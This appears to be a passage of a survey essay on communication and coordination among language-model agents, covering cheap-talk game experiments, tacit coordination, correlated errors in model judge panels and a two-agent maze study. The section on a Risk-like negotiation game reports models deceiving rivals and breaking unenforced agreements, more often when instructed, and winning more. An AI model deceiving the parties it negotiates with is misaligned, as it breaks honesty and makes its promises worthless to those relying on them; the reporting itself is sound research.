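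A Stag Hunt is different. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version, four players choose between stag and hare. If all four choose stag, each gets 10 points. Anyone who chooses hare gets 3 regardless of the others, and if even one player does so, those who chose stag get 0. All stag and all hare are both equilibria. If each of the other three chooses stag with independent probability $q$, stag is the better choice when

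$$10q^3 > 3, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \sqrt[3]{0.3} \approx 0.67.$$

A player who thinks each partner has a 60% chance of hunting stag expects 2.2 points from stag and should choose hare. If a message from each partner raises that chance to 90%, the expected score from stag rises to 7.3 points. The messages are also believable, because a player who expects the others to hunt stag wants to keep the promise, and one who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by fooling them. A player who sent a false message anyway, out of malice or by mistake, could leave the other three with nothing.

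### The one-word experiment

Madmoun and Lahlou had language models play this game, either without communicating or after each player broadcast a single word. Some groups contained four different models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3). Others contained two pairs, each from one model family.

| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one-word messages |
|---|---|---|
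| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two same-family pairs | 52.2% | 100% |

They call this a pilot study and don't state how many games they ran. The 30 trials per condition they report belong to a separate experiment on lessons from earlier games. The percentages would fit 90 rounds per condition, such as 30 games of three rounds each, but that is only a guess.

The effect is large, but the messages were single words with no reasons attached. "Stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds, only names an action, much as "Thursday" was enough to settle the delivery date when either day suited both agents. The instructions may also have helped, because they told each model to send a word that would help it coordinate with the others, while the silent groups received no such hint. Giving a third set of groups the hint without showing them anyone's word would have separated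 the two effects.

The difference between the silent groups is harder to interpret. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from one family may share patterns of behaviour that help them coordinate. However, the instructions identified players only by number, so the models had no information about whether they were playing with their own family. If one of the four families always hunted hare and the other three always hunted stag, every group of four different models would fail. But half of the possible pairs of families exclude the hare hunter, so about half of the paired groups would succeed, which is close to 52.2%. The payoffs also fit this explanation, if "cooperation" means that all four players chose stag. Players averaged about 1.6 points in the rounds that failed, and two stag hunters with two hare hunters would average 1.5. If this is what happened, the messages only had to get one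 cautious model to switch to stag.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages where interests conflict. In each round of a public goods game, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6 and is shared equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 of each token they contribute. Afterwards, players can spend a token to take three from someone else. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. By the game's formula, those contributions would have earned each player about 258 and 285 tokens without punishment, so punishment reduced the average payoff by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

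With a pot multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480.0. (Ten rounds of full contributions should pay 800, so either the players punished heavily or the games were shorter.) Messages also raised cooperation from 0% to 100% in a group of OpenAI models. But at that multiplier, each token returns exactly one token to its contributor and one to every other player, so players lose nothing by contributing and their interests no longer conflict.

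### Coordination without any messages

Parties with a common interest can sometimes manage without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who must match a stranger's choice often pick the option that stands out, which he called a focal point. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do this too. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and ran each question 90 times per model, in three different orders. If $n_j$ of $n$ players choose option $j$ out of $k$ options, the score is

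$$k \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen players match. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect coordination scores $k$. With five options, a score of 2.5 means that two players match half the time.

When instructed to match a partner, people scored 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.18 on the Nottingham ones. Llama models scored 2.24 and 2.50 among themselves, and Qwen models 1.92 and 2.14. When Aharon and colleagues pooled answers from Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family coordinated better because their answers varied less.

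One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first, which fails to coordinate them when the order changes. When the researchers advised the models to choose the option most unlike the others, almost all the models chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option.

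These results suggest that messages help more between model families than within one. Two copies of a model may find the same option obvious, but agents from different developers may need one of them to name an option, such as "Ontario".

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which players could not communicate and their interests partly conflicted. Two players each decide who should get every disk on a board. If they agree about a disk, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Playing against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points without special instructions, 29.1 when asked to maximise the joint total, and 27.3 when asked to maximise its own. The differences are small, but asking the model to maximise its own score did not raise it, because both players lost points on each disk they disagreed about.

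### Whether the content of messages matters

Cheap talk theory predicts that messages should help in a Stag Hunt and do little in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) compared four such games. Four small models, from the Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma families, played ten-round games in 19,200 pairs, apparently always against copies of themselves. Half of the pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before each round.

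In all four games, both players do better if both choose action A than if both choose B. In the prisoner's dilemma, A means cooperating. Snowdrift is similar, except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for each player. In Harmony, A is the better choice whatever the partner does, so there is nothing to negotiate.

| Game | Both chose A, without messages | Both chose A, with messages |
|---|---|---|
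| Prisoner's dilemma | 42.2% | 72.3% |
| Snowdrift | 48.3% | 75.3% |
| Stag Hunt | 55.9% | 82.5% |
| Harmony | 57.5% | 83.4% |

The gain is between 26 and 30 points in every game. If the models had been judging whether a promise was credible, the gain should have varied with the incentives. The high rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does not refute the theory, because the players didn't know when the game would end, and repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile. But the theory doesn't explain the gain in Harmony, where a sensible player would choose A even without communication.

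The explanation seems to lie in how the models played without messages. Across all games, players changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. In the silent games, 91.5% of the Qwen players changed their action every round, even in Harmony. The effect of messages varied by model, and in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, messages made play less steady.

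Lorè and colleagues tested whether the content of messages mattered by replaying decisions with altered text and measuring how likely the models were to switch. With Qwen, a partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, while unrelated text beginning "The sky is blue. Grass is green" lowered it by 7.4 points. With Falcon, the unrelated text had about the same effect (4.8 points) as the real message (4.4 points). With Gemma and Granite, the latest real message made almost no difference.

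When the same unrelated text appeared as a message from the partner, all four models became less steady than with no message. A real message did better than the unrelated text in every model, by 4.9 to 21.1 points. So content matters, but part of the gap exists because the unrelated text made the models less steady.

The models' responses to messages also depended on what the partner had just done. After the partner chose A, Gemma was 11.9 points more likely to switch if the message was selfish than if it was friendly. After the partner chose B, it was 24.3 points more likely to switch if the message was friendly. This somewhat resembles Farrell and Rabin's view that people take words seriously and then check them against other evidence. It could also be a simpler reaction to words and actions that don't usually go together.

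### Longer negotiation between rivals

A game that only one player can win is a harder test of whether promises hold. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a board game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, each trying to be the first to conquer two secretly assigned regions. On its turn, a player can open a private negotiation of up to eight messages. Players can agree to share information, send troops to help or refrain from attacking each other, but the rules don't enforce any agreement. Language models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families played, and some games included a human player. The study included over 1,100 games and more than 16,000 conversations.

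They then changed one player's options or instructions and compared its win rate over 162 starting positions.

| Change to one player | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Negotiates with one partner only | 16.7% |
| Bargains more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Seeks more support from opponents | 30.9% |
| Deceives when useful | 32.7% |

Talking clearly helps even here, because two players can share an interest for a few turns, such as stopping a third. But the other three players could still negotiate, so the silent player faced alliances it could not join, and the 12.3% therefore doesn't measure how much talk helps the group. Talk can't raise everyone's win rate, since only one player wins.

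The last row gives the clearest support for the sceptics. When instructed to deceive, the player sent a deceptive message in 83.0% of negotiations, up from 21.1%, judging by its private reasoning. It still kept 62.2% of its agreements, down from 70.6%, and won about 50% more often. This advantage probably depends on opponents who trust the player. Without special instructions, the models closed a deal in about 94% of negotiations, so they rarely refused a liar. If all four players lied this often, their promises would lose most of their value, and the game would move towards babbling.

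Yet the models kept about 70% of their agreements with nothing to enforce them. People kept 65.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, deceived more often than the average model (in 31.2% of negotiations, against 20.2%) but also kept more of its agreements (77.7%). This would fit a player that keeps agreements while they suit it and chooses carefully when to lie, but it would also fit a model with some general inclination to keep its word. The win rates don't show which explanation is right.

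### What the sceptics concede and what they deny

Game theorists can accept most of what proponents of dialogue claim about parties with a common goal. Black and Hunter's agents, which build an argument from both sides' beliefs, have no incentive to hide a premise. A brief message can move players in a Stag Hunt from 3 points to 10. Parties whose interests partly differ can still share information, though less precisely.

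Skeptics argue that accepting a good argument does not bind a party to act on it. Alice may follow Bob's argument for mutual cooperation, find no flaw in it, and still earn more by defecting. Bob knows this, so her agreement gives him little assurance that she will cooperate.

Cox could fairly reply that dialogue changes what the parties want, while the theory takes their payoffs as fixed. Sometimes the change is easy to trust. If the shop's agent and the courier's agent discover that a delivery before the market opens suits them both, neither has a reason to break the agreement. A party's claim that the conversation has changed it is harder to trust, because a party that had not changed could gain by making the same claim. Gemini lost nothing by saying that Claude had convinced it of Cox's proposal, and it would have lost nothing if the statement were false.

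The better objection is that agents don't always follow their incentives. Farrell and Rabin admit that people lie less than the theory predicts. They cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk achieved larger gains from trade than self-interested players with private information could in theory, and conclude that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Developers might train language models to be similarly honest, and a promise from such a model would then carry information. But its partner would first have to know that the model was honest, and the model could not establish that just by saying so.

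## Whether different models bring independent judgement

Two honest agents can agree on a mistake. Suppose the shop's agent and the courier's agent each answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a van will fit down a lane, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, that answer is right only 80% of the time, so the second agent adds no information.

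Most real pairs of models make errors that are neither independent nor always shared. To measure the overlap, researchers mark each model's answers as right or wrong and calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With a correlation of 0.6, an answer that both models give is right 84% of the time.

### The effective number of voices

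A formula from survey sampling converts the average correlation among $n$ models into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

It comes from the variance of an average, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the derivation for votes. The same steps work for estimates. Suppose each model's estimate has error variance $\sigma^2$, so that each pair of models has covariance $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of the average adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances and divides by $n^2$:

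$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

Five models with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as $5/3.4$, or about 1.5, independent models. If each model's estimate of a driving time has a standard error of 10 minutes, the average of five estimates has a standard error of 4.5 minutes if they are independent and 8.2 minutes with this correlation. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 1.7 here.

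*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) describes five models whose answers had a correlation of about 0.52, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. That correlation includes agreement on right answers, so it is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than a correlation between errors would be.

The formula does not measure the accuracy of a majority vote. Three judges who rarely make mistakes, but mostly make the same ones, have a low effective number even though their majority vote is usually right.

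### Measurements across model families

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

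Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related. A buyer who chose them because they came from different developers would have got almost identical judgements.

Different models still make less similar errors than copies of the same model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on small models that made rough estimates of quantities. The error correlation was 0.91 between two estimates by the same model and 0.59 between two by different models. Thirty estimates were therefore worth 1.08 independent estimates when they came from one model and 1.65 when they came from different models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models judged the quality of product data, the correlation was 0.53 between models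 from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. Its 21 judges were worth 2.6 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli estimates that differences in question difficulty explain at most about a third of the panel's shortfall relative to independent judges on any of three tasks.

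Kohli counted a model's answer as wrong if it differed from the one that most of 100 people chose, and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. A model that sided with 45 of the 100 people could therefore count as wrong. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same kind of questions and found that 32 judges counted as only about 2 when measured against the majority answer. But when they measured how each judge departed from the full spread of human answers, the same judges were as diverse as 4.2 to 6.5 people. The models probably do share blind spots, but some of their apparent shared errors are shared readings of ambiguous sentences.

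*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. However, errors can be correlated even when forecasters reason well, because they all face the same unpredictable outcomes. Two ideal forecasters who both gave an event a probability of 0.7 would both be off by 0.3 if it happened and by 0.7 if it did not.

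### Whether better models err more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers. In the set of 71 models, they estimate that the rate of identical wrong answers is about 13.5 percentage points higher when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer adds only 2.2 points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often just because both are right. If $c$ is the share of questions on which they agree and $c_0$ the share expected from independent models with the same accuracy, their similarity is

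$$\frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}.$$

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions. If they err independently, both are right on 81% of questions and they pick the same wrong answer on another 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models were more similar to each other, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. There is little evidence about architecture in the strict sense, but a preliminary analysis in the same study suggested that using Mamba, a recurrent design without attention, may not be enough to increase diversity.

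Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each judge had to pick the better of two replies, and the table gives the results for 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
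| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models from rival companies had the fewest effective voices but the most accurate vote, so the number of effective voices is a poor guide to which panel to use. It does show how little these models add to each other. Their vote was only about a percentage point more accurate than their average member. On a second set of questions, about the safety of replies, their vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for their average member.

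Part of this trend could come from mistakes in the answer keys. If two judges each err independently on 4% of questions, and the key is wrong on another 4% at random, both judges will usually be marked wrong where the key is wrong. Each will appear to err on nearly 8% of questions, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46, although their real errors are unrelated. As judges improve, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

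Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation among ten open-model judges barely changed (0.21 to 0.23). But those judges erred on more than a third of the questions, so a few wrong labels would affect their results much less than Claude Opus 5's.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides a counterexample. Over 62 tasks, the errors of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, were nearly uncorrelated (0.12), while the errors of a group of weaker models had a correlation of 0.90. On balance, errors still seem to grow more alike as models improve, because this finding recurs across hundreds of models and several kinds of question. It is hard to say how much more alike they become without cleaner answer keys.

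### Post-training and the manner of a conversation

Model family may also be the wrong basis for choosing models. For *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 940,000 short exchanges among 11 models from four families. In each exchange, one model replied to a forum post and a second model replied in turn. They then searched the replies for hedging, meaning words that soften a claim.

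To isolate the effect of post-training, the study generated another 1.6 million exchanges between four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, all built on the same base model. One version had learned from the output of DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length. It hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself, but in only 16% of replies to two versions trained with recipes called Tülu. This 18-percentage-point gap was larger than any hedging gap the study found between model families in a matched comparison.

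The title is stronger than these results support. Changing the partner shifted the other three versions' hedging by only 6 to 8 points, so the headline figure comes from one unusual version. The first replies, which had no partner to respond to, are also ambiguous. Post-training changed their hedging rate by up to 76.5 points when the researchers searched whole replies, but by up to 19.5 points when they searched only the last paragraph. The largest gap between families was 23.4 points.

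Differences in hedging can't show that two models judge independently. Two models can share the false belief that a bridge is closed, even if one says "the bridge is closed" and the other says "the bridge may be closed". Two models that hedge equally often can also make quite different mistakes. Hedging can show that a model's way of speaking depends on its training and on whom it is talking to, which matters in dialogue because a partner may give more weight to a claim stated flatly. But the measurement is rough, since the word search for hedges had only fair agreement with a language model that labelled the same Llama replies (0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

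Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o raised different objections in Cox's conversations, but this evidence has the same limitation, because measuring error correlation requires answers that can be marked right or wrong, and objections can't be. A better test would separately ask the four Llama versions the same questions, with known answers, and compare their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues did something similar when they gave three small models a round of reinforcement learning. The average correlation between the resulting judges' errors fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. But all three models received the same kind of training, so the result doesn't show what different kinds of training would do.

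### When agreement is a good sign

Kohli's results show that the judges were still more likely to be right when they agreed. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel's vote overall. But independent judges would have been right almost every time they all agreed.

A model's agreement with itself can be weak evidence that its answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed repeated answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those confident answers were wrong. In a small exploratory check, GPT and Claude models also shared some confident errors more often than chance would explain.

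The case for mixing models goes back to methods such as ReConcile, which Justin Chen, Swarnadeep Saha and Mohit Bansal introduced in 2023. In ReConcile, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discussed a question, stated how confident they were, and chose an answer by weighted vote. When the researchers used three copies of ChatGPT instead, accuracy on questions that need several steps of reasoning fell by about 7 points. ReConcile also beat each of its members answering alone. Comparing the mixture with copies of one model is a sound approach, but replacing Bard and Claude 2 with ChatGPT changed the members' ability as well as their diversity. Three copies of the strongest member would have been a fairer test.

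#### Agreement as a reason to stop

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between two different models to decide whether they need to debate. The models answer separately, and the process ends if their answers match. If not, they debate, and if they still disagree or keep swapping answers, other models join and vote. Liu and colleagues call the first match a reliable signal because more than 75% of the matching answers were right.

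That figure means little without a baseline. Llama-3.1-70B alone averaged 76.5% on the six sets of questions, and Qwen2.5-32B alone averaged 75.1%. Two models will match more often on sets with easy questions, so showing that agreement is informative would require comparing accuracy on the matched questions in each set with each model's accuracy on the whole set.

The complete method has better support. Liu and colleagues compared it with each model alone, with repeated answers from each, and with debate among copies of each. It beat all of these on four of the six sets, including GPQA, where it scored 54.0% against 49.5% for the best alternative. On common-sense questions, repeated answers from Qwen did slightly better (85.2% against 84.9%). But the method brings in extra models for the hard questions, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from the difference between the initial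 two models.

#### Why the kind of question matters

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for mixing models. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate answers to each problem. The first method chose the most common of the twelve. The second had four models from different families solve the problem separately and chose the answer most of them agreed on. On 30 competition problems from 2024, the first method scored 36.7% and the second 56.7%. On 674 olympiad problems, the scores were 65.4% and 72.6%. On GPQA, the mixed panel led by only 2.6 points, which could be chance.

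The studies of judges seem to conflict with this because they mostly used questions with two or three possible answers, on which models that are both wrong usually give the same answer. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. In the opening example with a correlation of 0.6, the agents were right 84% of the time when they agreed. If they gave the same answer in only a third of the cases where both were wrong, that figure would be 94%, the same as for independent agents answering yes-or-no questions.

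Liu has a formula for the errors that agreement can never reveal. Let $M$ models have average accuracy $a$ and error correlation $\rho$, and let $s$ be the chance that a model that errs picks the most tempting wrong answer. With $k = 1/\rho - 1$, the probability that all of them agree on that answer is

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}.$$

Four models with an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.5 would all err on 12.3% of questions. If a question has only one wrong answer ($s = 1$), they all choose it whenever they all err. If each model instead picks a given wrong answer in half of its errors, all four choose that answer on only 0.8% of questions. The shares Liu measured follow this pattern: no problems in the 2024 competition, 3% on GPQA, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

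Two agents that separately calculate the same arrival time, to the minute, have good evidence that they are right, but they have much less if they both just answer "yes" when asked whether the lane is wide enough.

### Mixed panels against their best member

Liu's main results compare the panel with repeated answers from Qwen. They don't include the other members' own scores, so one of them, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, might have done as well as the panel on its own. Liu also reports experiments that matched panels for size and accuracy, and found that four different models beat 32 samples from one. This makes it less likely that a single strong member explains the gain.

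Other studies suggest that a group rarely beats its best member. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible group of three from 30 models and had each group vote on multiple-choice questions. The vote beat the group's best member in 10% of cases. Kim also tested what happens when the best member isn't known in advance, by choosing it on half the questions and comparing it with the vote on the other half. The vote won in only 19% of cases. Kohli's panel matched its best judge on one task (72.0% against 71.8%) and scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two others. In *SynthAVE*, however, the 21 judges together beat every individual judge.

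Copies of the same model are not a neutral baseline for dialogue, because repetition can itself sway the reader. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), one model reads several candidate answers and writes the final one. The apparent benefit of different candidates depended on whether they were compared with a single candidate or with the same candidate repeated.

### What disagreement can add

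The members of a panel can also be too similar. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. In every case they tested, some replacement raised both the panel's accuracy and its diversity, even though the added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd out of 32 in accuracy and replaced judges from the top six. The accuracy gains were small, from 0.1 to 1.1 points on 1,000 questions, and Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same questions. Still, a panel seems to benefit from replacing a strong judge that repeats the others' judgements.

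Disagreement may help more when agents have to act. *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (Zengqing Wu and Takayuki Ito, EMNLP 2025) compared agents that talked and then decided for themselves with agents that had to settle on a common decision, using simulations of disaster response, the spread of misinformation and contributions to a public good. Groups that kept some disagreement explored more options and coped better when conditions changed. For example, three vans looking for a way across a flooded town are more likely to find one if they don't all try the same bridge. This kind of diversity doesn't require different model families, since copies of one model with different instructions could also split up. It doesn't help when choices have to match, as when agents must agree on a delivery day.

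Kim's results also suggest a way dialogue could help. In every group of models Kim examined, some member was right on at least one question that the best member got wrong. A vote usually discards a correct answer that only one member gives, but in a discussion that member could explain its reasons.

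## Whether agreement in conversation becomes correct joint action

To act together, agents must mean the same thing by what they agree on and then do it, even after one of them has explained a right answer to the others. Davidson and colleagues used mazes to test how well 32 models do this. A model can also work on a maze alone, so the experiment can separate skill at mazes from skill at working with a partner.

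### The maze experiment

The main experiment uses six-by-six mazes, with half of each maze hidden from each agent. Walls fill about 30% of the cells, and the route takes 7 to 9 steps on average. The agents may describe the maze however they like. An agreed move takes effect at once, and a step into a wall ends the game. Each pair has up to 50 turns.

Every model first worked alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. The half-maps are the fairer baseline because the model has to combine the same information that a pair of agents would. Each model then worked with a copy of itself, and some also worked with a different model, from the same developer or another one.

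Because the agents wrote freely, Davidson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read each transcript and extract the agreed moves. If $a$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and $b$ is the distance still to go from the pair's last valid position, the score is

$$\frac{a-b}{a}.$$

On an eight-step route, a pair that stops two steps short scores 0.75. A pair that reaches the goal scores 1, and a pair that ends up further away than it began scores below 0.

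This score measures what the agents agreed in writing, because neither of them moves separately. The scoring program also tries many ways of reading the coordinates and uses the one most favourable to the pair. Two agents that write the same coordinates but interpret them as different cells could therefore get full marks, as long as the route works on one reading. If they moved separately, they would go to different cells, so the scores may overstate how well the models would coordinate real actions.

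### Solo skill and joint skill

About half of the models solved nearly every maze alone with the full map. About a third did clearly worse when given the map as two halves, and almost all did worse with a partner than alone. GPT-4.1-mini could solve mazes by itself, but two copies of it reached the goal only 1% of the time. The success rate for two copies was 13% for Grok-3, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4, 66% for o3 and 97% for GPT-5.

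Some of this gap may come from the format. A model working alone submitted a whole route and could review it first, while a pair could not take back a move once both had agreed. The instructions also told the models to hurry because the game was timed. This probably hurt pairs more, because checking that a partner has understood takes extra messages. Scoring errors also lowered a few results. For example, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the program counted as a failure.

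GPT-5's result suggests that the gap can close. Its few failures came from a coordinate format that the scoring program did not recognise, and its copies lost hardly any performance on 8×8 and 10×10 mazes. The other strong models that Davidson and colleagues tested on these larger mazes did much worse. Mazes of this size are probably too easy to separate the best current models.

### The same coordinates for different cells

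The two copies of Grok-3 that confused rows and columns show how a misunderstanding can look like a dispute about facts. One agent used (1,2) to mean row 1, column 2, the cell to the right of the start, which was open on its map. The other read it as column 1, row 2, the cell below the start, which was a wall on its map, so each was right about the cell it had in mind. The first agent made things worse by also describing (2,1) as open, although its map hid that cell.

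If both cells had been open, the agents could have agreed to "move to (1,2)" while one meant right and the other meant down. A sentence at the start, such as "I write the row first", would have prevented this.

Stronger models are more likely to write such a sentence. In its opening message to a copy of itself, o3 defined a full coordinate scheme and a starting position, asked for the missing information and proposed next steps. GPT-4.1-mini explained what the symbols meant but did not define a coordinate scheme or its starting position.

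To see whether such grounding goes with better results, Davidson and colleagues used language models to label about 2,600 transcripts from 53 pairings. For each agent $i$, let $g_i$, $s_i$ and $m_i$ equal 1 if the agent confirmed the start and goal, shared its map, and tried to merge the two maps. Let $R$ be 2 if the pair merged the maps at the outset, 1 if it did so gradually and 0 if it never did. The grounding score is

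$$X = \frac{1}{8}\left(R + \sum_{i=1}^{2} (g_i + s_i + m_i)\right).$$

Pairings with higher grounding scores got further through the maze (correlation 0.69). Grounding seems to help partly by making planning possible. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, while pairs that worked out their route as they went averaged 0.47. But in the statistical model, planning ahead added about 0.24 with full grounding and made no clear difference without grounding, which makes sense because planning a route from half a map is mostly guesswork.

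These are correlations, and stronger models may both ground more and read maps better. The analysis adjusts for model strength only by sorting models into three broad groups.

### Pairs from different developers

The next table covers four models from four developers. The figures in brackets are each model's score when paired with a copy of itself, and "stronger" means the model with the higher of these scores.

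| Stronger model | Weaker model | Score when the stronger speaks first | Score when the weaker speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini (0.90) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.76) | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Grok-3-mini (0.90) | GPT-4.1 (0.55) | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Grok-3-mini (0.90) | Claude Sonnet 4 (0.48) | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.76) | GPT-4.1 (0.55) | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.76) | Claude Sonnet 4 (0.48) | 0.86 | 0.68 |
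| GPT-4.1 (0.55) | Claude Sonnet 4 (0.48) | 0.61 | 0.54 |

A mixed pair usually did no better than two copies of its stronger member, and often did worse, even though the stronger model could veto any bad move. All six pairs scored higher when the stronger model spoke first, though in three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The same pattern held for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did.

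Claude Sonnet 4 paired with Gemini was the exception to the upper limit. The pair scored 0.86 when Gemini spoke first, compared with 0.76 for two copies of Gemini. But the margins of error touch, and the pair's average over both speaking orders is 0.77, so this is weak evidence that the mixed pair did better than its better member.

A mixed pair can also do worse than either model does with a copy of itself. Two copies of Grok-3 scored 0.41 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. The mixed pair scored 0.42 when Grok-3 spoke first, but when GPT-4.1-mini spoke first it scored 0.16 and solved no mazes.

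Ability explains much of this, but having different developers seems to matter too. Davidson and colleagues suspect that models work better with their own family, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash but gained nothing from working with GPT-4.1. That comparison is not enough, since Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the better partner. Their published scores allow a fairer one. Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini do about equally badly with copies of themselves (0.36 and 0.39), and both worked with the same two larger models. These are the averages over both speaking orders:

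| Smaller model | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Flash-Lite was the better partner for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4.1-mini was the better partner for GPT-4.1. A general difference in ability between the two small models can't explain this, so each seems to benefit from a partner in its own family. Pairing models across families lowered scores by about 0.10 to 0.13. Both small models still did better with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with GPT-4.1, so for GPT-4.1-mini, having a better partner mattered more than having one from the same developer. The comparison involves only four models and doesn't show whether shared data, shared post-training or something else is responsible.

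### Useful and harmless disagreement

Pairs of copies of one model argued less than mixed pairs. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the copies' odds of any disagreement were 0.60 times those of mixed pairs. If a mixed pair disagreed in half of its games, a comparable pair of copies would disagree in about 38%. When copies did disagree, they were about as likely as mixed pairs to argue about strategy or notation.

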